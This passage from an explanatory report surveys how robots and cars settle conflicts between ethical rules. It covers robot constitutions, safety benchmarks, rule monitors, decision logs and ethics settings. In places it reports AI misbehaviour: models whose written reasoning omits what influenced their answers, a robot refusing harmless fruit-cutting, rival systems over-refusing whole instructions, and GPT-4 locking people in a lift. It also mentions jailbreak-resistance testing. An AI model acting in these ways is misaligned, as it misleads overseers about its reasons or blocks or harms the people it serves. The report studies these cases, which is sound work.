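| The default, or one swap of neighbouring rules | 5 |

The wearable sensor study similarly recommends keeping constraints such as safety fixed while letting values such as privacy and autonomy vary within limits.

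Deadlines and thresholds can take any value, so nobody can check them one by one, but a solver can treat a setting as an unknown and search all its values at once. In Feng and colleagues' formal version of the SLEEC language, a time limit can be a number that the robot looks up, such as one the user has chosen. If the user could choose how long the robot must wait before calling for help against their wishes, the solver would find that the waiting rule conflicts with the smoke alarm rule only when the wait is two minutes or longer. The designers could then offer any shorter wait without checking those two rules again.

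## What if the rules are given to a language model in plain words?

A solver can check only rules written in a formal language. Many newer robots plan with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Such a model can take its rules as ordinary sentences. A care company could write "respect her privacy unless she is in danger" and leave the model to work out how that applies when she is lying on the bathroom floor.

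*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how one current Google DeepMind system divides the work between two models. A vision-language model talks to people, monitors the robot's video feed, plans the steps of a task and tracks whether each step is finished. It passes the steps to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into movements. The latest version of the action model, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), came out in November 2026.

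A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language for the model that plans the robot's actions. Developers can use it in three places:

- **The prompt.** The model receives the text along with every request, so an edit takes effect at the next request.
- **Training.** In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers by a written principle and then learns from the rewritten answers. An edit has no effect until the developers train the model again.
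- **A separate check.** A second model reads each planned step and answers whether it violates the constitution. An edit takes effect at the next check.

Training can completely hide how a model ranks its principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain that Constitutional AI picks a principle at random for each round of criticism. If one principle protects privacy and another protects safety, the procedure does not specify which prevails, and the model's ranking emerges from thousands of separate judgements.

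A separate check can also be ordinary code, but such code usually covers only the mechanics. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), general-purpose language models control two robot arms, and a guard limits every command to what the arms can safely do. The guard doesn't check what the arms are cutting, so that judgement is left to the model. Four of the six models tested refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

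### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

An early robot constitution belonged to AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 in which a language model controlled robots and criticised its own plans. People wrote its rules by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, argued that hand-written rules would miss too many rare dangers, and generated rules from pictures instead:

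1. They took a frame from a video of an ordinary home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The vision-language model invented situations to fit the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw produced a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
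4. A program went through the rules and added each one to the constitution only if it said something new and caused no ethical conflict.

They also had a language model amend the rules. The model generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats. For example, a robot that took Asimov's First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because cutting a patient injures them. The amended law allows the robot to minimise harm.

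One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to prioritise people's safety and well-being, to respect their privacy, and to get consent before acting. The first rule seems to favour sending the nurse a picture of the woman on the floor. But that rule also covers her well-being, and being filmed against her wishes would harm it. The constitution has no clause like Asimov's "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law", so the model has to decide which rule takes priority.

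To measure compliance, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. The model receives a constitution, a scene and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is how often its answer matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. They tested 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024.

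| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended once | 25,856 | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| "Good Person" (two lines), amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

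The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the 87.7% in this table and a lower score from a stress test. In normal use, the constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because without a constitution the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

The constitution behind the headline score is also about 50,000 words long and takes more than three hours to read. A two-line text did slightly better in normal use, but it leaves almost everything to the model's idea of a good person, so an inspector who read it would learn very little about what the robot would do.

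The same text can also affect two models differently. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, since people had labelled only 163 of the instructions. Six generated rules raised agreement for both models, with Gemini reaching 94.7%.

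In a live demonstration over video, a model with a generated constitution correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and objected when a hand was on the cutting board instead. Another time, it objected to cutting the banana because its constitution protected fragile items and it counted a banana as fragile. People writing or reviewing a rule about fragile items would probably not expect it to ban slicing fruit.

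### Newer benchmarks and their limits

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos and limits that depend on the robot's body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5, violated these limits at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. Further training can help. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason about such constraints before answering achieved the best results at the time.

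*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands to its tools, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Asking a person would be useful in cases where the rules don't settle what to do. A fourth version, from November 2026, tests whether safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% on it.

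Hansen and Xu report that their planning model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. It also stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and has it resume work once the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of stop as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. A care company that used it to choose a response to the woman's fall would break that condition.

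### One text, several readings

He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Asimov's Three Laws and the job of running a lift. In the scenario, a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seem not to know this ask to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. The First Law can support either decision because it forbids both injuring people and letting them come to harm, but includes no rule for comparing the two.

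Some ambiguity comes from how people write a rule, and some appears only when a model applies it. "Minimise harm" could refer to physical injury alone, or also to distress and damage to reputation. On the narrow reading, a picture of the woman on the floor does her no harm, so the robot should send it. On the broad reading, the robot has to weigh her humiliation against the risk of a late ambulance. A model applying the rule may also switch between the two readings from one night to the next.

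Courts have ways of limiting this. They follow earlier rulings, let higher laws override lower ones, and can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. He and colleagues argue that methods for training models on written principles have no comparable safeguards, and they tested two remedies:

- **Rule refinement** rewrites the rules that cause disagreement, much as a government agency turns a vague law into detailed regulations.
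- **Interpretive constraints** leave the rule alone and add instructions on how to read it, such as following its literal wording or its purpose.

They used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a panel of language models judge whether responses complied with the rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly. When ten judges answer a yes-or-no question, a five-to-five split gives an entropy of 1 bit and a nine-to-one split gives about 0.47 bits. Both remedies reduced entropy significantly.

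These were conversations, so the effect might be larger or smaller for robots. Judges can also agree on a bad decision. If a developer told every model to read "harm" as physical injury only, the judges would probably agree that the robot should send the picture. That instruction would have much the same effect as ranking safety above privacy, so anyone inspecting the constitution also needs to see the instructions for interpreting it.

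### Turning a sentence into a check

Designers can let people write rules in plain words without having a language model interpret them while the robot moves. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, do this for laboratory robots. Their language model translates each safety rule in advance into six fields. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, becomes:

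| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination does not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Ordinary code turns these fields into a monitor. Before each movement, the monitor compares the proposed action with a record of what every container holds, then allows, modifies or blocks the action without using the language model.

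Yang and colleagues trained the translator on 812 examples, which they made by rewording 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements and experts. They tested it on rules from a kind of source it hadn't seen. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule covers, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. Simulated robots had unsafe events in 23.8% of runs with monitors from this translator, and in 39.5% with monitors from the same language model before training.

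The monitors worked better than one would expect from the 23.1% because the code can supply some of what the translation leaves out. If the translator identifies the right substances and actions, the monitor can look up in a table whether the substances are incompatible.

A further test used 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. The monitors caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised seven false alarms. When the researchers supplied perfect translations, the monitors caught 54, so bad translation accounted for 13 of the 29 misses. They still missed the other 16 because LabGuard had no suitable type of monitor, such as one that tracks reactions that give off heat.

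The monitors intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps in simulated laboratory tasks, and the robots completed at least as many tasks as before. But the simulator supplied the monitors with data on what was in each container, whereas a real robot could misread a label.

### Planning around each rule

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, keep the rules in words throughout. Their system, RuleGraph, starts with six principles about privacy, property, physical harm, hazards, careful handling and clear exits. A language model turns these into rules for the objects in a particular building, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". When someone gives the robot an instruction, RuleGraph then works as follows:

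1. It splits the instruction into parts and judges whether each has a legitimate purpose.
2. It selects the relevant rules and writes a goal from the legitimate parts.
3. It writes a separate plan for each rule. A simulator checks that the plan is physically possible, and a language model judges whether it obeys the rule. The judge never sees the planner's justification, so a persuasive excuse can't save a bad plan.
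4. It merges the plans in pairs and checks each new plan against both sets of rules, until a single plan satisfies every rule. If it can't find one, it revises the goal or refuses.

In one test, a robot was told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RuleGraph moved the mitt and left the oven off. An earlier system, RoboGuard, uses a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic, and in this case the translation forbade the robot to switch the oven *off*. RoboGuard's checker worked correctly, but the rule it enforced was wrong. LabGuard's translator could make a similar mistake, so someone should read each translation before the robot uses it.

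Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph with GPT-4o on 97 long instructions, most of which combined harmless tasks with a dangerous one. It handled 81 correctly (83.5%), while the rival systems handled less than 20% correctly, often because they refused the whole instruction. None of the final plans included a dangerous task, and the other 16 instructions ended in incomplete or faulty plans or unnecessary refusals. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with one plan for all the rules, correct results fell to 65. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a set with no dangerous tasks.

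RuleGraph has no written ranking of its six principles, but one of its steps can put one principle ahead of another. Before planning, it discards any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. Suppose the nurse asks for a picture of the woman, and one rule forbids taking pictures in the bathroom. RuleGraph drops the privacy rule if the model judges the request legitimate, and drops the request otherwise. The conflict between safety and privacy therefore depends on what the model counts as legitimate, and someone reading the six principles couldn't tell how it would be settled.

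### Plain words compared with a coded ordering

Most people find a few sentences easier to read than a table of priorities or a chain of "unless" clauses. The woman could quickly read RuleGraph's six principles and object to one of them. But a model may not follow a sentence that everyone understands, as Han and colleagues found with their household scenes, whereas a coded ordering determines which rule prevails.

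Plain-language rules have their biggest advantage in cases nobody foresaw. A SLEEC rule about cameras doesn't apply when the robot overhears a private phone call, but a language model told to respect privacy may well apply that principle to the call. Rules can also carry over to new kinds of danger. The six rules that helped both models on the injury questions all came from altered pictures, not injury reports.

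The same flexibility makes the robot harder to predict. A coded ordering always produces the same decision from the same description of a situation. With a constitution, the decision also depends on the model, so a manufacturer may change the robot's priorities by installing a new model, even if the text stays the same. An owner could not detect that change by reading the constitution.

An edit's effects can also be harder to contain than in a lexicographic ordering. In LabGuard, a new sentence changes one monitor, though the software rejects sentences it can't translate, and staff need to know when that happens. In a prompt, the model reads the new sentence together with all the others, so any of its answers could change. Sermanet and colleagues amended their 128 rules once, with each amendment meant to fix a fault. Agreement with people fell by five percentage points, which means at least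 one answer in 20 went from right to wrong.

The average score can hide such changes, because new mistakes may cancel out improvements. If the care company adds "unless she is in danger" to its sentence about privacy, the model might also treat a skipped meal or a late tablet as danger and send pictures of those too. The company should therefore run the same few hundred cases before and after the edit and read every answer that changed, including those unrelated to falls.

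## How can people find out which rule decided a robot's action?

Comparing answers before and after an edit shows what a robot would do in test cases, but after a real incident, people want to know why the robot acted as it did. Suppose the woman falls again, and her care robot sends the nurse a text alert but no video. The ambulance comes late, and her daughter asks which rule led to the robot's response. Nobody can answer reliably unless the robot kept a suitable record at the time.

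### What a record must contain

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide a robot's decision into five stages: it obtains information, analyses it, generates possible actions, selects one and performs it. For ethics, they think the key stages are generating the options and choosing between them. A record therefore has to include the actions that the robot rejected. Here is one for this fall, with invented numbers:

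```
time           02:14:07
settings       version 12
ranking        serious harm > autonomy > privacy
tolerance      risks within 0.005 of the lowest count as equal
perceived      person on bathroom floor, awake, speech confused
               nurse has asked to see her
               person refused video on 3 March
considered     A  live video   risk 0.010   violates autonomy, privacy
               B  text alert   risk 0.011   violates nothing
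               C  no reply     risk 0.200   violates serious harm
rules checked  serious harm, autonomy, privacy
action         B
decided by     autonomy (B over A), serious harm (B over C)
```

The deciding rule depends on which rejected action the daughter asks about. The robot rejected the video because of the autonomy rule, and it rejected not replying because of the serious harm rule. The privacy rule did not affect the choice, because the autonomy rule had already settled the comparison with the video. If she asked the company to take privacy off the list, the robot would do the same thing next time.

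The other entries help to locate a fault. If the robot had perceived a person resting, the fault would be in its fall detector, and changing the ranking would not help. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives an example in its fictional case about Rose. Her robot's log recorded no fall, but it did show that the robot lost its connection to the home's sensors and asked aloud for help with that.

The list of actions shows that the robot never considered a voice call, which would have let the nurse hear the woman without seeing her. A log of only the chosen action would not show this. People can also check the predicted risks. If text alerts after such falls really carry a risk of 0.030, the robot's prediction was wrong, and the same ranking would have chosen the video had the prediction been right.

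Finally, the record must include the version of the settings the robot was using, including tolerances. If the company cuts the tolerance to zero the next morning, anyone who replays the night's events with the new settings will wrongly find that the robot sends the video. With the original settings, an investigator can rerun the comparison from the record and check that it produces action B.

### The ethical black box

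*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and relevant data on its internal state. Charisi and colleagues wanted it to also log the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out exactly why a decision was wrong. Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) reports that the project behind the idea built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO.

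*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft specification for a recorder, which anyone may use for free. The recorder keeps one record about the robot (its name, maker and a responsible person), one about the state of the log, and a long series about what the robot is doing. The records in this series can cover motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, camera images, sound, commands, replies and decisions. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest.

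Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft's designers also want robots to use the recorder to answer "why did you just do that?", but acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

The decision field is optional. It holds a four-digit code and, if the maker wishes, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot logs code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" as it turns left. An entry for the woman's fall could give "video refused" as the reason, which would identify the rule that excluded the video. But the draft has no fields for rejected actions, predicted outcomes, violated rules or the settings version.

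A manufacturer could add these, since the draft allows up to 99 custom fields. The version should go into each decision's own record. If the company stored it in the single record about the robot and overwrote it at each update, every past decision would seem to come from the newest settings.

The draft also lets the manufacturer choose which number stands for which decision, so a log could follow the open standard and still be unreadable to an outsider without the manufacturer's list of codes. Bremner and colleagues note that companies with recorders in their partly autonomous vehicles let only their own experts see the data. They argue that the value of outside scrutiny outweighs any fear of liability. A company may have a fair claim to keep secret how its fall detector works, but it has a much weaker claim to withhold the codes, the ranking and the tolerances, because the daughter needs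 them to find out what the robot was set to do.

Privacy is a harder problem. The draft suggests storing a camera image perhaps every ten seconds, which comes to 8,640 pictures a day in the home of a woman who refused video. The robot could store only its conclusions, such as "awake, speech confused", but then an investigator couldn't check whether she was confused. As a compromise, the robot could keep images only from the minute around an ethical decision, encrypted so that opening them requires her permission or an investigator's authority. The company should ask her about this separately, since she may feel differently about a sealed recording than about a live picture.

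Overwriting protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If the recorder holds one day of data, a daughter who complains a week later will find no record of the decision. The robot could copy its decision records to longer-term storage, which would take very little space. The record above takes less than a kilobyte, while the draft's example camera image takes about 300 kilobytes.

### Mock accidents

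RoboTIPS, the UK research project that developed the recorder, tested it in staged investigations. In July 2022, five volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot playing a care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the logs, then correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, a team in Oxford investigated a fictional girl's distress over her robot dog. The scenario included a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour, and the investigators used the logs and testimony to find the cause of its misbehaviour.

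*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of a third trial. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul is lifting alone when a box drops on his face. The recorder was designed to log 12 values every second, covering muscle signals, the resulting commands, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

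All the readings went to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague. The investigators had low confidence in that finding because a real fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals.

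They also pointed out that a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed, and the team now recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is working. Similarly, "violates nothing" in an ethical record could mean that the action satisfied every rule or that the check never ran. The record of the woman's fall therefore lists the rules checked.

The investigators found the data hard to understand and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. In retrospect, they would have read the log before interviewing witnesses so they could ask better questions. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, because they record only part of what happened. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues also treat a robot's account as one source to weigh against human witnesses and experts.

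These trials are good evidence that a recorder helps people find technical faults. The exoskeleton case involved a power cut and the toy case involved a virus, so neither tested whether investigators could trace an action to the ranking of two ethical rules.

### IEEE 7001

The IEEE approved its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021. It sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues explain the investigators' levels in their paper on the draft. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) lists the levels for users, including a fifth level that the earlier paper left undefined.

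| Level | Users get | Investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the robot works in different scenarios | A recording of the situation around the robot |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the robot just did | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
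| 4 | A brief explanation of what it would do in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it. For users this isn't so, and a maker could provide a simulation without a manual.

For the public, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add information about the data it collects. At level 2, certifiers get a description of the system and of how the maker validated it, and at level 3 they get a simulation. Lawyers first get proof of certified quality management, then an ethical risk assessment and evidence of ethical governance, and at level 4 complete audit trails of all three.

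A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a claim of compliance alone means very little. Winfield and colleagues want makers to state the level for every audience. They illustrate this with two fictional products, an internet-connected teddy bear called RoboTED and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes planned by a company called nextVac.

| Audience | RoboTED's levels | Levels nextVac requires |
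|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

nextVac decides against logging reasons because its cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That seems sensible for a vacuum cleaner. A care robot that chooses between safety and privacy needs at least level 4 for investigators, and even that may not be enough. A log with the reason "video refused" would meet it without listing the other actions or their risks.

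Researchers have assessed real robots in other ways. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues used BS 8611, a British guide to finding and reducing ethical risks. Under IEEE 7001, Paul's exoskeleton would reach roughly level 2 for investigators, and the playback tool they asked for belongs to level 5.

The IEEE's catalogue lists the 2021 version by Winfield and colleagues as active and the most recent. Its drafters hoped it would be used on real robots and lead to specialised versions for fields such as healthcare. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers, using the draft. The designers thought transparency was important and difficult, and welcomed support, but many did not find the recommendations particularly appropriate.

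### Explanations from rules and from language models

*Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) adopts a definition of transparency that covers both models people can interpret and explanations produced after the fact. A robot could use either to answer the woman in the same friendly voice, but the two kinds of answer deserve different amounts of trust.

A program can explain a decision by filling in a sentence from the decision record: "I sent a text instead of video because you had refused video, and video would have lowered your risk by only 0.001." Someone can check each part against its entry in the record. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues similarly ask in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that decisions be "derivable from, and explained by" the algorithms that made them.

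Bremner and colleagues write the reasoning in their robot's ethics layer as beliefs, goals and rules, and log each step, so that a person can follow how the robot's beliefs led to its actions. Sensor data and control signals alone wouldn't show this. The researchers say explanations are often hard to extract from numerical scores and virtually impossible to extract from neural networks. But explanations are easier to get from a simple weighted score. With weights of 1000 for harm and 5 for privacy, a program could report that the video would have reduced the harm penalty by 1 and added a privacy penalty of 5.

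A language model that plans a robot's action can also write a fluent explanation of it, but nothing guarantees that the reason it gives influenced the plan. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The test used quiz questions, and newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures may not apply to robots. But the results show that a model can leave out what influenced its answer even in reasoning it writes before answering, and there is no reason to expect an explanation written afterwards to be more complete.

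Investigators can test a composed explanation by changing the factor it mentions. Suppose the planner's explanation is that it withheld video because the woman had refused consent. Investigators can run the same scene with her consent on file. If the robot still withholds the video, her refusal probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one. They should repeat both versions several times, because a language model's answers can vary. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends the same kind of test for accidents in general, asking whether one event would have happened without another.

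It is safer to use a language model to reword a record that the rules produced. The model could put the entry about autonomy into words that a confused or frightened person can understand, in her own language. It might still add a reason that isn't in the record, so the robot should store the original entry next to the sentence it spoke. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of IEEE 7001 had a similar worry and debated whether to ask for explanations at all. A plain log leaves the interpretation to people, whereas an explanation generated by the system can introduce its own errors.

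### Do displays and explanations help people?

In an early experiment in 2017, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson showed 45 people a video of a small wheeled robot exploring a room. About half of them also saw a live display of which parts of the robot's plan were active. When asked what the robot was doing and why, those who had seen the display scored an average of 3.4 out of 6, compared with 1.9 for the others. More of them also said that the robot was "thinking", although they didn't rate it as more intelligent.

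The robot had simple goals and faced no ethical conflicts, and the questions tested whether people understood what they had just watched. Predicting how a robot will choose between safety and privacy in a new situation is harder.

Too much detail can lower people's trust in a system. Schor and colleagues cite an experiment by René Kizilcec on an online course where students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless it showed them how it had worked out the mark. When it gave them more detail, their trust fell again. A robot could therefore start with a one-sentence explanation and show the full record only to people who ask for it.

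Explanations can also create too much trust. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and note that people already tend to assume automated systems are right. Makers who measure success by how well users feel they understand a robot could miss this problem. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire in English, German and Italian that covers how explainable, legible and predictable a robot seems. This measure of perceived transparency is useful for comparing designs, but a robot that gives clear but false explanations might score well on it.

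The care company could test the woman's understanding more directly by describing a few invented falls and asking her what the robot would do in each. After hearing that the robot sent a text because she had refused video, she may believe that the camera will stay off whatever happens, but version 12 would send video if the text alert were riskier by more than 0.005. If she gets that case wrong, she has misunderstood the settings and can still ask the company to change them.

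## Who should be allowed to change the priorities, and what protects the settings?

If the woman asks the company to change version 12, someone has to decide whether she has the right to make that change. An ethics setting is a value or choice that alters the priority ordering and that someone other than the programmer can change. Most of the dispute over who should control these settings concerns self-driving cars, where the choice can kill people who had no part in it. A personal ethics setting lets each user choose what the car does when it can't avoid a collision, while a mandatory setting makes every car follow the same rule, which users can't change.

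### Consent and blame

*You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (Millar, 2014) compares the choice with medical treatment. A doctor who treats a patient without seeking informed consent is liable. Millar suggests that a maker who does not get the user's consent where "deep moral commitments" are at stake could similarly be selling a defective product. In later work, he describes machines as moral proxies, which carry out moral choices on someone's behalf. He thinks the user should make those choices, so designers should build in options where they reasonably can.

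The comparison with a patient who refuses an operation is weaker for cars, because the patient mainly risks her own life, while a passenger who tells her car to protect her at all costs puts the risk on pedestrians who were never asked for their consent. It fits the woman's camera much better, because a picture of her on the bathroom floor exposes only her.

Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, objects that a setting "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer". If the setting relieves the company of responsibility, the user may be solely responsible for a death in an unavoidable accident. The death may even count as premeditated if the user foresaw it, since someone choosing a setting at home has time to think, unlike a driver reacting in a fraction of a second. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues' defence, that nobody knows the circumstances in advance, only partly answers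 this objection. A user who picks "protect me first" doesn't know who will die, but does know it will be someone outside the car.

A free choice of settings would also permit unjust ones. Lin's examples include an owner who values his own life over all others, and a wider range of options could let people discriminate by race or sex. Regulators could ban the worst options, but Lin's point about blame would still apply to the rest.

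### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control with three positions. In altruist mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoist mode, it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts all lives equally, minimises deaths, and breaks ties with a default or a random choice.

Contissa and colleagues' case for letting the passenger choose is partly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save his own life, even if several pedestrians die, may have a defence called the state of necessity. A programmer who writes the same decision into the car months earlier probably has no such defence, because he is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence can apply again if the passenger makes the choice, because her life is at stake. She might still have to pay compensation.

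By their own account, however, the defence requires a present danger, and a passenger who sets the knob in her driveway isn't in danger. They also accept that a driver who lets the car run into several people instead of swerving into one can say that he didn't actively kill anyone, but an owner who programmed the car's choice in advance can't. So when the passenger is safe whatever happens, the knob has no effect and the car kills as few people as possible.

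A real car deals in probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position x is the weight of the passenger's life, and the pedestrian's life gets 1 − x. With one person on each side, the car stays on course, endangering the pedestrian, if

x × passenger's risk from swerving > (1 − x) × pedestrian's risk from staying on course

At x = 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian. If swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5 and staying on course would kill the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, the weighted risks are 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the pedestrian, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted risk would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

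The knob's most selfish settings are hard to defend. If a passenger valued her life 99 times as much as a stranger's, her car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to her, even though swerving would most likely kill nobody. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for such settings, and want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. A maker whose knob allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the user. The law could cap how many times more the passenger's life counts than a stranger's. With a cap of 2, the car could put its passenger first only when her risk was more than half the pedestrian's.

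Someone also has to decide what "impartial", the middle position of the knob, means. Suppose the car can endanger either one pedestrian, who would die with a probability of 0.9, or three passers-by, who would each die with a probability of 0.6. Minimising expected deaths means endangering the pedestrian, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. Minimising the risk to the worst-off individual means endangering the three. Contissa and colleagues find the second answer counterintuitive, because someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would face an average risk of 0.45 instead of 0.225.

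### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller argue in *Autonomous cars* that personal settings lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone ends up worse off. They imagine three people in two cars, each equally likely to be the one travelling alone. The cars meet, and everyone in one of them must die. If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own passengers, chance decides which car is lost, and an average of 1.5 people die.

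The example can be extended to mixed choices. Assume that a harm-minimising car gives way only when it carries fewer people than the other, and that chance decides when neither gives way. A driver whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna then has these chances of dying:

| Setting in Johanna's car | Other car minimises harm | Other car protects its own |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

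Whatever the other car does, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all face a risk of one in two when it could have been one in three. Gogoll and Müller argue that even people who would like to be generous will eventually switch once they see selfish drivers taking advantage of them. They propose that the state require a single industry standard that minimises harm to everyone affected.

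This standard is hard on people who travel alone, since they always die in the example. Gogoll and Müller admit that it might encourage people to share cars, which they think would be fine, or even to pay others to ride with them, which they consider highly unlikely.

A more serious objection is that people may not buy cars with a mandatory setting. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a 2022 survey in the UK and Japan, found that fewer people were willing to buy a driverless car with any particular mandated setting than one with no setting specified. Since driverless cars should prevent many ordinary accidents, mandating the rule that saves the most lives in a dilemma could lead to more deaths overall. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers cause 10 deaths a year per 100,000 cars, while driverless cars cause 2 with a mandatory setting and 2.1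 with personal ones. If half of drivers switch under the mandate and 60% switch when they can choose, the average is 6 deaths with the mandate and about 5.3 with choice. The advantage of choice disappears once everyone has a driverless car.

The survey also casts some doubt on the assumption that people would choose selfishly, since most of the Japanese respondents wanted driverless cars to put pedestrians first. But some who gave that answer in a questionnaire might choose differently for a car carrying their own children.

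### No setting, or a default

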